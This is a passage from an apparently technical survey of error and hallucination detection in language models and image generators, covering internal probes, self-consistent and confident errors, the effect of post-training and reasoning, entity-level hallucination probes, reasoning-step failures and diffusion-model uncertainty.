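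In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether a probe could predict a model's verdict on its own answer. After Gemma 3 27B had answered a trivia question, they showed it the question and its answer again and asked whether the answer was correct, Y or N. It answered Y for 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the line break directly after the answer, before the request for a verdict, predicted the verdict with an AUROC of 0.986. A combination of the answer's log-probability, the model's stated confidence and the answer's actual correctness scored 0.908. Word frequencies and text lengths scored only 0.564, so the probe is unlikely to rely on such surface features.

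This probe predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is right. A detector that copied Gemma's verdicts exactly would flag 32% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones, for an AUROC of 0.65. The answer's log-probability did better, at 0.76. So the 0.986 can't be compared with the scores of ordinary error detectors.

To test whether the activations influence the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues damaged the model's input and then repaired one part at a time, using 1,000 questions:

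1. They replaced the vectors for the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which removed the information about what the answer was.
2. They ran the model and recorded its verdicts.
3. They ran it again, but restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer.
4. They repeated this for other positions and layers.

The measure was d′, which is 0 if the model outputs Y equally often for right and wrong answers and grows as the two rates move apart. The damage reduced d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the hidden state at the line break in layer 30 raised it to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the answer in layer 15 recovered all of the loss.

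Probes could also predict the verdict from the activations at two later positions, but restoring those activations had no effect in any layer, unlike at the earlier positions. This is direct evidence that a probe can read information at a position where that information does not influence the model's behaviour.

Replacing only the line break's hidden state with an average barely changed d′. Replacing that of the answer's last token in layer 27 lowered d′ to 0.82, and replacing both lowered it to 0.31, so the two positions seem to contain overlapping information.

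The two studies' results don't conflict. Roy and colleagues tested whether a change before the answer makes a model write a correct answer, while Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a change after the answer affects how the model judges it. A model may be able to reject an answer without being able to find a better one. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, because Kumaran and colleagues got similar results with Qwen2.5 7B, which the steering study also used.

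The interventions also differ. Steering adds a single direction, whereas restoring a hidden state puts back all of its numbers (5,376 in Gemma), including any information about what the answer was. Later layers might use that information to evaluate the answer again, without using the direction that the probe found. A more direct test would restore only the part of the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether d′ still recovers.

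A warning from an error detector is useful even if the model itself doesn't use the information that the detector reads from its activations. Whether the model uses that information matters for correcting errors by changing activations, and a probe's AUROC doesn't measure this.

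## Confident and repeated errors

Most of the scores described so far rely on signs of uncertainty, which two kinds of error may not show. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model gave a high probability. A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that the model repeats in every new sample.

Confident errors and repeated errors often coincide, but neither implies the other. For example, a model might give a wrong name that is four tokens long, with a probability of 0.82 for the first token and almost 1 for the other three. The geometric mean of these probabilities is 0.95, so the answer looks very confident. But ordinary sampling picks a different first token 18% of the time, and the chance that fifteen samples all repeat the name is only about 5%. Conversely, a model asked for the capital of Australia might divide its probability among "Sydney" (0.40), "It's Sydney" (0.30) and "The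 capital is Sydney" (0.30). Every sample wrongly names Sydney, but the most probable answer has a probability of only 0.40.

### What a common misconception should look like

Suppose the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia appears so often in a model's training data that the model learns it as firmly as any true fact. Token probabilities should then fail to flag the error, as explained earlier. Results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, provide some evidence for this. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) tested three models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The average log-probability of the answer had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 on TriviaQA.

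Dropout should fail too, although this is an inference and not a measured result. A belief learned from thousands of examples probably survives losing a few random units, so the dropout mean would be high and the variance low, and both would make the answer look safe. Even exact Bayesian inference wouldn't help, because the posterior favours weights that explain the training data, and the answer in that data is Sydney. Dropout might still expose the error if Canberra also appeared fairly often as the answer, since some masks could then change the model's answer to Canberra.

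A probe can detect a misconception only if its activations differ from those for a true fact. They might differ if the training text includes corrections ("many people think it's Sydney, but…"), or if questions that invite misconceptions have a recognisable style. Zhou, Medina and Chawla's probes had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 on TruthfulQA, clearly better than log-probability. But for Gemma 3 12B, a score computed from the raw logits reached 0.79 and beat every probe. The study doesn't separate misconceptions from other wrong answers to the same questions, so it tests these predictions only loosely.

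### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated self-consistent errors in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions, and proceeded as follows:

1. Generate one answer to each question with greedy decoding, and have Llama 3.1 70B compare it with the reference answer.
2. For each wrong answer, sample fifteen more at a temperature of 0.5.
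3. Call the error self-consistent if all sixteen answers mean the same, and inconsistent otherwise.
4. Build one dataset for each kind of error, with equal numbers of errors and equal numbers of correct answers.

The table gives the AUROC of four kinds of detector, averaged over the four models and two sets of questions. The detectors are average log-probability, P(True), semantic entropy and probes on the answer's last token.

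| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, trained on the same questions' dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy drops from the best of the three training-free methods to the worst. It scored below 0.5 in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset, and 0.52 and 0.54 in the other two. This follows almost directly from the definition. If every error in the dataset has an entropy of zero, a correct answer can at best tie with an error, and correct answers that vary even a little look more suspect than the errors.

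The drop for probes is more informative, because the definition of self-consistent errors doesn't guarantee it. It also probably understates the problem, because each probe was trained on the same kind of error it was tested on. The 0.81 comes from a probe trained specifically on self-consistent errors, and a probe trained on an ordinary mixture of errors might do worse on them.

In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked for a signal that remains when all samples agree. Softmax keeps only the differences between raw scores, so scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 14, 12 and 11. Their method averages the raw scores of the chosen tokens and treats a low average as a warning of error, on the theory that a model produces larger scores for material it has learned well. On questions where every sample had the same meaning, semantic entropy had an AUROC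 of exactly 0.5 (chance level), while the raw scores reached a modest 0.59 to 0.67 without needing labelled examples.

### A second model as a reader

Tan and colleagues base their remedy on the observation that different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly small overlap for a related kind of error, in which a model gets a question wrong although it can answer it correctly under another prompt. Of the errors made by either of two models, between 9% and 16% were shared by both.

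The remedy is a cross-model probe. A second model reads the question and the answer, and a separate probe uses its hidden states to estimate whether the answer is wrong. The final score is

(1 − λ) · own probe's score + λ · second model's probe's score

where validation data determine λ, a number between 0 and 1. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes trained on the same dataset, and from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes trained on the other one. The second model only has to read the answer once, which takes much less computation than sampling ten or more new answers.

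The choice of second model affects how to interpret the gain. For Qwen2.5 7B on SciQ, the original probe scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 in combination, so the answering model's own activations added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5 72B, the best λ was 1, which gives those activations no weight. A probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored only 0.813 alone but raised the combined score to 0.845, so a weaker second model can still add information. When the second model is ten times larger, the gain may come mostly from its better knowledge, and Tan and colleagues don't compare their method with the obvious alternative of letting the larger model answer the question.

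### Larger models and reasoning models

Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors in total, but a larger share of those errors are self-consistent. This could be one reason why agreement detected DeepSeek-V3's trivia errors so poorly in Ou and colleagues' benchmark.

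Written reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be turned on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times in each mode. Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If a model gets a problem wrong four times and three of those answers are identical, the chance is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3), or 0.5.

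Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks). For the 32-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49. The models fail on different problems with reasoning than without it, which could have distorted the result, but the increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough problems with at least two errors in each mode. Reasoning also made the models much more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37% to 14%.

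The log-probability of the answer was even less reliable. With the 8-billion-parameter model, a high log-probability predicted a correct answer when reasoning was off but a wrong one when it was on. A detector set up for one mode could therefore rate wrong answers as more trustworthy than correct ones in the other.

### Confident errors after post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026), Huang, Li and colleagues measured how post-training, the stages that turn a base model into an assistant, affects confident errors. They define a confident error as a wrong answer whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of at least 0.95. They tested five base models and their post-trained versions, all with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed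 493 as real mistakes.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share of all errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 11% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 5% |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 16% |

Before post-training, confident errors made up less than 1% of all errors in every model.

Part of the increase comes from the prompt, because the post-trained models received the questions in a chat format and the base models did not. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on three post-trained models without the chat format, and these still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. They conclude that changes to the weights explain most of the increase, but their counts don't support this for Qwen3 8B or Llama 3 8B. Removing the chat format eliminated about 66% of the increase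 for Qwen3 8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 49% for Mistral 7B. The counts also differ between experiments (Qwen3 8B has 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in another), so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction.

Another experiment followed one Llama 3.1 8B model through its training. The base model made 63 confident errors. Training on example responses raised the number to 258, preference training to 621, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards to 852. The answers stayed about three tokens long, so length doesn't explain the rise.

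The paper's explanation concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on preferences. Each training example contains a preferred response and a rejected one, and the loss is

−log sigmoid(β · Δ)

Here Δ measures how much training has widened the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, and β is a constant. The loss keeps falling as Δ grows, so no gap is large enough to minimize it. This shows that DPO permits unlimited confidence on its training examples, but not that the confidence must spread to unrelated facts. When Huang and colleagues capped the gap, Mistral 7B made 35% fewer confident errors than with ordinary DPO after eight passes through the training data, but only 2.4% fewer after one.

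### Remedies and detectors for confident errors

Huang and colleagues also tried five remedies that don't require retraining, and wanted each to keep at least 97% of the correct answers. One remedy, DoLa, picks tokens by comparing the predictions of late layers with those of earlier ones. The results are for Llama 3 8B Instruct.

| Remedy | Confident errors removed | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
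| Prompt that asks the model to admit uncertainty | 5.6% | 65.2% |
| Second turn in which the model reviews its answer | 4.9% | 81.4% |
| Vote among ten sampled answers | 6.8% | 97.4% |
| DoLa | 8.3% | 97.1% |
| Withholding answers with high entropy | 4.8% | 97.0% |

The paper describes all five as removing 4.8% to 8.3% of the confident errors under the 97% requirement, but only the last three met it. Some of the improvement may also be noise, since confident errors fell by 3.7% in a separate test on Mistral 7B under the control condition, which had no remedy. Without the requirement, entropy thresholds removed between 28% and 65% of the confident errors across four models, but also removed 12% to 47% of the correct answers. Some of that loss might be acceptable in a system that can pass withheld answers to a person.

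To compare detectors, the researchers took 500 wrong and 500 right answers from each of two models, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. Agreement among ten samples had an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B. The answer's probability did better, with 0.66 and 0.72, and the entropy of the last layer's predictions did best, with 0.69 and 0.73. Three other scores, based on the gap between the two leading tokens and on how the prediction changes between layers, ranged from 0.50 to 0.70. The study didn't test dropout. Token scores evidently still help separate right from wrong answers when confidence is very high, although a fixed threshold of 0.95 would miss all of these errors.

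Agreement between samples performed poorly because many confident errors are also repeated. When resampled at a temperature of 0.7, Mistral repeated 68% of its confident errors and Qwen repeated 72%. The rest were not repeated, which confirms that confident errors and repeated errors are distinct.

Probes separated confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.82 in three versions of Mistral 7B. The AUROC was already at least 0.73 at the eighth of 32 layers, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the internal representations show no early warning. The probes and the output scores used different sets of answers, so the probes' lead over entropy is only approximate. Nobody checked whether the probes were detecting obscure subjects instead of false answers.

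### Errors that come from the context

Models often answer using a retrieved document or an earlier message, and that text can be wrong. Zhou, Medina and Chawla had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions to contain plausible falsehoods. Three models answered each question fifteen times with no passage, with the correct passage and with the false one. The researchers then selected questions that a model answered mostly correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with the false one.

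The uncertainty calculated from the raw token scores stayed low even when the passage conflicted with what the model had learned, and for Gemma 3 12B it fell and varied less. However, this measure averages the least uncertain tokens of each response, so it could miss uncertainty about a single name.

Whether such an answer counts as an error depends on the definition, as with the Sherlock Holmes example. A model that repeats a false passage has followed its source faithfully. Its confidence may correctly reflect how well the answer fits the passage without indicating whether the passage is true.

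It isn't clear whether probes can do better here. According to the paper's abstract, its probes capture these changes in behaviour, but the reported AUROCs come from TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and mathematics questions without added passages. A conflict between a passage and stored knowledge might be detectable from the activations, but checking this would require training and testing probes on answers given with false passages.

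Even harmless context can cause confident errors. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six. They then added a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and collected the questions that the model now got wrong. About 20% of these errors had a first-token probability above 0.5 for Mistral 7B and above 0.9 for its Instruct version, which fits the finding that post-training increases confidence. In *HACK*, Llama 3.1 8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when instructed to give truthful and meticulously accurate responses. Probes trained specifically on the confident cases handled them 1% to 5% better than general methods.

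### How many errors are this hard to detect?

The studies do not all measure the same share. Confident errors, as Huang and colleagues define them, make up 5% to 16% of all errors after post-training. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, 10% to 40% of errors are more certain than the threshold that best separates right from wrong answers, and the corresponding range in *HACK* is 9% to 43%. However, these two studies count only errors on questions that the model can otherwise answer, and their thresholds can be far below 0.95. Tan and colleagues show the numbers of self-consistent errors only in a bar chart. Ma, Pan and colleagues report the error rate among unanimous answers, which is nearly half in some datasets, rather than the share of errors that are repeated. Zhou, Medina and Chawla give no share for errors from misleading context.

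A detector that misses all of these errors can still be useful for the rest. Each pair of answers that goes into AUROC contains exactly one error, so if h is the share of errors that are hard to detect, and the correct answers are the same for both kinds,

overall AUROC = h · AUROC on hard errors + (1 − h) · AUROC on other errors

Semantic entropy has an average AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors, so its overall AUROC would be 0.84 if 10% of errors were self-consistent, but only 0.67 if half were.

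Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 300 are wrong, and 30 of the wrong ones are self-consistent. A detector flags 80% of the other errors, none of the self-consistent ones and 10% of the correct answers. Withholding the flagged answers cuts the error rate from 30% to about 12%. But self-consistent errors now make up 36% of the remaining errors, up from 10%, so a second check that also relies on agreement would catch a smaller share of errors than the first did.

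## Detecting errors in long texts, reasoning and images

Most of the detectors described so far give one score to one short answer, but many outputs are right in some places and wrong in others. A biography may contain forty names and dates, three of them invented. A solution to a maths problem may go wrong in its fifth line, and a generated photograph may show a dog with five legs. To build a detector for such outputs, researchers first have to decide what counts as one error, where in the output to look for it, and how to combine many readings into one score.

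### Invented names, dates and citations

The thorough way to check a long text is to split it into separate claims and search for evidence on each one. A single sentence can require dozens of searches, which is too slow while a user waits. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) looks instead for invented entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates and citations. A claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence, but an entity occupies a definite run of tokens, so a probe can score it as the model writes it.

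To get training data, the researchers asked five models for long, detailed answers about scientific topics, famous people, published research and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model, then marked the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". They counted both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinations, so a real but obscure person counts as a hallucination if the search finds no evidence of them.

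These labels contain many mistakes. A human annotator agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of them but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

If the test labels had mistakes at these rates, and the mistakes were unrelated to the probe's scores, even a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of at most about 0.82. The best probes scored about 0.90 on long texts, so either the labels are more accurate on ordinary model outputs than on planted errors, or the probes have partly learned to predict the labeller's mistakes. The second explanation is possible because the same system labelled the training and test texts.

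### Scoring an entity

The linear probe is a logistic regression on the hidden states of one layer, about 95% of the way through the model. It estimates the probability that each token belongs to an invented entity. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. Suppose the phrase "born in 2002" has four tokens with scores of 0.05, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.85, and only the last two digits are wrong. The highest score is 0.85, whereas an average of 0.26 would hide the error.

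Training has to allow for the same problem, because the label covers the whole phrase even if only one token is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore minimise a mixture of two losses:

(1 − ω) · token loss + ω · span loss

The token loss compares every token's score with the label of its entity, and weights tokens inside entities ten times as heavily as the others. The span loss compares only the highest score in each entity with the label, so it is low when at least one token of an invented entity scores high and every token of a genuine entity scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the probe learns first from all the tokens and later mainly from the most informative ones.

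A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small adapters in all the layers before the probe. This makes signs of error easier to detect, but it changes the model's activations and therefore its text. A penalty for deviating from the original model's token probabilities keeps the change small. With a suitable penalty, the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B on long texts was 0.890, and a judge model chose the altered model's responses 52.8% of the time.

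### Probes compared with token scores and semantic entropy

The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B, then for Llama 3.3 70B. LongFact contains requests for long factual answers, and HealthBench contains medical requests not used in training. For TriviaQA, the researchers scored only the entity that answers the question. MATH contains competition problems with no entities to mark, so they gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token.

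| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.71 / 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.78 / 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.85 / 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.88 |

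The probes outperform the output scores by the widest margin on long texts, where a token often has a low probability because the model could have mentioned many different things next. On short trivia answers, plain token entropy beat the linear probe for the smaller model. The comparison doesn't combine the probes with the output scores, so it can't measure how much activations add to those scores.

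A detector with an AUROC of 0.90 still makes many mistakes. With a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the genuine entities, the LoRA probes caught 68% of the invented ones on LongFact for the smaller model and 72% for the larger one. In a biography with 36 genuine entities and 4 invented ones, a user would see about six warnings, about three of them correct.

The results on MATH are surprising because the probes learned from names and dates, not from calculations. The paper suggests that the probes detect a broader signal of correctness. Length may also contribute to the results, because a solution's highest token score tends to rise with the number of tokens, and longer solutions are more often wrong.

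### Reusing probes and labels

Short trivia answers are much easier to label than long texts, but probes trained on them worked poorly on long texts. They scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long texts, however many training examples they had. Probes trained on long texts lost less than 0.05 when applied to short answers.

Labels did transfer well between models. A probe for Mistral Small 24B was within 0.02 of its usual AUROC when the training texts came from Llama 3.1 8B. To build a detector for a new model, one can therefore run that model over texts that are already labelled and train on its hidden states.

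Probes could also detect invented entities in texts that another model had written, with scores typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. Like the results from Mrykhin and Malykh's probes, this suggests that much of the signal comes from a capable model reading the text rather than from a trace left by inventing the entity. Probes on larger models did better whichever model had written the text. This may be because larger models know more facts, but their LoRA probes also had more trainable parameters.

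CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues found much weaker transfer in an earlier study, *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* They trained probes to mark the parts of a text that its source doesn't support. The probes did well on the task they were trained for but poorly on the other tasks. They also did poorly on natural hallucinations when trained on ones that people had edited in, which is a reason to train on a model's own mistakes.

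Entity probes can miss errors in how a sentence connects real entities, and better labels alone won't fix this. For example, "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1911" is false because her 1911 prize was in chemistry, but the person, the prize and the year are all real. The labelling system sometimes handled such cases by marking a longer phrase, which catches more errors but makes it less clear what the probe is supposed to find.

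### Why a wrong step can be followed by confident ones

Suppose a model has to work out the cost of 17 tickets at £6 each, plus a fee of £8. It writes "17 × 6 = 92" and then "92 + 8 = 100". The first result should be 102, so the final answer is wrong. But the second sum is correct, and each of its tokens may have a probability close to 1, because a token's probability measures how well it fits the text so far, including any mistakes. Averaging the token probabilities over the whole solution can therefore hide the one low-probability token in the first step.

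An "error" in reasoning can mean a wrong final answer, the earliest invalid step, or the step after which the model no longer recovers. A solution may contain an invalid step but still end with the right answer because the model corrects the mistake later. A detector for wrong answers may be unable to find the step that caused them.

In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, Theron (October 2026) tested whether four open-weight models of 7 to 15 billion parameters report less confidence when they make a mistake. After every step of a maths solution, the models wrote one percentage for their confidence in that step and another for their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the reference solutions but not the percentages, located the first wrong step in 2,017 solutions, all to problems that the tested model sometimes solved.

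The models' average stated confidence that they were still on track ranged from 95.1% to 99.9% at the first error and from 95.5% to 100% in solutions without errors. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of errors for Llama 3.1 8B, and at no more than 1.6% for the other three models. Theron also calculated AUROC separately for each step position, because later steps are more likely to come after an error, so position alone could make a detector look useful. These AUROCs were between 0.500 and 0.561, close to guessing.

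Lowering the models' stated confidence did affect their answers. When Theron replaced the percentages at the wrong step with 10% and let the model continue, it reached the right answer 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often than with 95%. But the same change after a correct step lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points, so it helps only if a detector can tell where the errors are. The experiment tests only the confidence that models write down, and their activations might still differ at the first error even if the percentages don't.

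### Probes on reasoning

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe on the last token of a solution by Qwen2.5 3B predicted wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.823 for agreement among five solutions, 0.676 for the sequence log-probability and 0.674 for stated confidence. On separate test problems for four other models, the probes' AUROC was lower, between 0.72 and 0.85.

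A probe that used only the first step of the 3-billion-parameter model's solutions scored 0.787, while a classifier that used the words of that step scored 0.59. The paper concludes that the model detects its own errors from the start and conceals them. A simpler explanation is that the probe recognises hard problems. Each label records whether the whole solution failed, so a high score at the first step doesn't mean the first step is wrong. This would fit the finding by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues that early reasoning mostly reveals how hard a question is.

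The paper's own controls partly support the simpler explanation. On 18 problems that the model sometimes solved, wrong solutions did get higher error scores than right ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the reported difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.953. For a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the equivalent figure is about 0.54. With 12 solutions sampled per problem from the 3-billion-parameter model, choosing the one with the lowest error score gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote.

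Text can also provide a stronger baseline than token scores. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes on hidden states from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters working on hard maths problems. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.81 on both models. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work or backtracks, reached 0.78 and 0.77 respectively. The gap was statistically reliable but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance for concluding that a probe uses information from the hidden states.

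### Finding the step where a solution fails

Subhnil and colleagues also tried to locate the step that made each failed solution unrecoverable. To define this step, they cut the solution off at various points, let the model continue several times from each, and recorded how often it reached the right answer. Suppose eight continuations from each point give the following success rates, where step 0 is the problem before any reasoning.

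| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Best rate from this step on | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

The solution becomes unrecoverable at the first step where the best remaining rate is 0.1 or less, which here is step 4. The rate also falls at step 2, but the model can still recover from there. If the solution is already unrecoverable at step 0, the problem was probably too hard for the model from the start. If it never becomes unrecoverable, the model could have recovered at every point tested.

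A probe trained on final answers was worst at catching solutions that a single step had ruined, which are the failures that matter most for this purpose. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for the 8-billion-parameter model missed 81% of these solutions and 47% of those that stayed recoverable. This may be because reasoning after a fatal mistake can be consistent with that mistake, and so resemble a correct solution. Another probe, trained on the success rates using the same hidden states, gave the ruined solutions lower scores than the recoverable ones. The hidden states therefore contained information that separated the two groups, but the probe trained on final answers didn't use it.

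No individual probe located the fatal step better than a rule that always picks the point a fixed fraction of the way through the solution, regardless of content. The rule does well because fatal steps typically come late, about 70% to 75% of the way through. For the smaller model, a probe trained to find the step did not beat the rule in any of its ten runs. A guess counted as correct if it was within two steps of the fatal one. Averaging several probes beat the rule in one of two set-ups.

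These results don't rule out a better probe. The researchers estimated the success rates from only 4 to 16 continuations, so the labels are noisy, and for about half the solutions the software took the final step's hidden state from a position in an earlier step. A search that restarts the model from different points found 80.4% of the fatal steps, but it used the same continuations that the researchers had used to label those steps as fatal. Locating an error inside reasoning is still much harder than predicting that the answer will be wrong.

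### Why pixels are a poor guide to errors in images

A diffusion model starts with random noise and runs a network repeatedly, often about 50 times, to turn it into an image. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the software removes some of it. The network predicts one number for each value in the image, not a probability for each of several options, so its output has no equivalent of a token probability.

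It's also less clear what counts as an error. Many different images could satisfy a request for a picture of a black swan, and there is no reference image to compare them with. Researchers often measure the quality of whole sets of images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of image features in a generated set with those in a set of real photographs. A lower FID is better. To test a detector, they discard the images it rates as most suspect and check whether the FID of the rest improves more than if they had discarded images at random.

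How much each pixel varies across several generated versions of an image can substitute for token probabilities, but it doesn't reliably indicate errors. A small shift in a gravel path can change thousands of pixels without making the picture worse, while a fifth leg on a dog may change only a few. *BayesDiff* (2023) estimates pixel variance by applying a Laplace approximation to the network's last layer and tracking the uncertainty through the denoising steps. According to *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues, 2025), the images that BayesDiff ranks as most uncertain mostly have cluttered backgrounds.

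In *Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, De Vita and Belagiannis (2024) measure sensitivity to noise instead. Near the end of generation, they estimate the finished image, add fresh noise to it five times, and calculate how much the network's predictions vary at each pixel. This needs only 20 extra network runs, but it also treats every pixel as equally important.

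### Comparing images by their content

Jazbec and colleagues keep the idea of comparing several versions but compare what the images show:

1. Generate an image from some random noise with the trained model.
2. Draw new weights for the network's last layer from a Laplace approximation.
3. Generate another image from the same noise with these weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are five additional images.
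5. Convert all six images into lists of features with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.
6. Calculate the entropy of the features, treating each one as normally distributed.

Apart from a constant, this entropy is

½ · Σ log(vⱼ + σ²)

where vⱼ is the variance of feature j across the images and σ² is a tiny constant that prevents the logarithm of zero. The user still gets the original image, and the other five serve only to score it.

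Like Monte Carlo dropout, the method measures how much several plausible networks disagree, but it creates these networks by randomly changing the last layer instead of applying random masks. It generates each additional image with one set of weights from start to finish, as the Bayesian formula requires, whereas *BayesDiff* draws new weights at every step.

The researchers generated 12,000 images with each of two models and kept the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty. The table gives the FID of the images they kept. Realism and rarity scores measure how far an image's features lie from those of real photographs.

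| Images kept by | ADM model | U-ViT model |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.31 | 9.46 |
| Pixel variance from a Laplace approximation | 11.20 | 9.16 |
| Pixel sensitivity to noise | 11.39 | 9.20 |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 |
| Realism | 9.76 | 8.24 |
| Rarity | 10.09 | 8.37 |

Both pixel-based scores did little better than random choice, and one did slightly worse than random for ADM. Generative uncertainty lowered FID by 10% and 17%. When Jazbec and colleagues used their own sampled images but compared pixels instead of features, the score became sensitive to backgrounds again, so the choice of features matters a lot.

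The realism score did as well as or better than generative uncertainty by some measures. With U-ViT, it kept a larger share of images that resemble real photographs (70%, compared with 64%). However, it needs a reference set of real photographs and lost more variety. Combining the two scores lowered the FID for U-ViT to 7.60, so they detect partly different faults.

FID also can't measure how often the method is right about an individual image. Some subjects produce higher uncertainty than others, so the filter changes the mix of subjects as well as removing bad images. With human ratings of each image, researchers could calculate an AUROC, as they do for text.

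The standard version needs 250 network runs on top of the 50 that make the original image. Making one additional image in 25 steps takes a tenth of those additional runs, and the FID for ADM was then 10.36, still clearly better than random choice. CLIP is suited to ordinary pictures, so the method would need a different source of features for other data, such as molecules.

The same Bayesian approach works for variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a distribution over a short list of numbers and then reconstruct the image from it. *Bayesian generative models can flag performance loss, bias, and out-of-distribution image content* (López-Pérez, Miani and colleagues, 2025) uses a Laplace approximation to estimate uncertainty about the network's weights, which dropout also measures. On photographs of skin, the resulting score correlated strongly with reconstruction error, while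 the spread of the compressed image's distribution did not. The scores for individual pixels also revealed ink marks and rulers that didn't belong in the picture.

### Monte Carlo dropout in image generators

Dropout is straightforward to apply to an image generator trained with it. *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis* (2024) describes a network in which each pass switches off entire channels, which are grids of values that respond to one kind of feature. The output is the average of the resulting images, and the uncertainty is the standard deviation at each pixel.

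*General Intelligent Imaging and Uncertainty Quantification by Deterministic Diffusion Model* (2024) applies dropout at every step of a diffusion process that reconstructs images from measurements. The network outputs a predicted image and an estimate of its error. Differences between the images predicted under different dropout masks indicate model uncertainty, and the estimated errors indicate data uncertainty.

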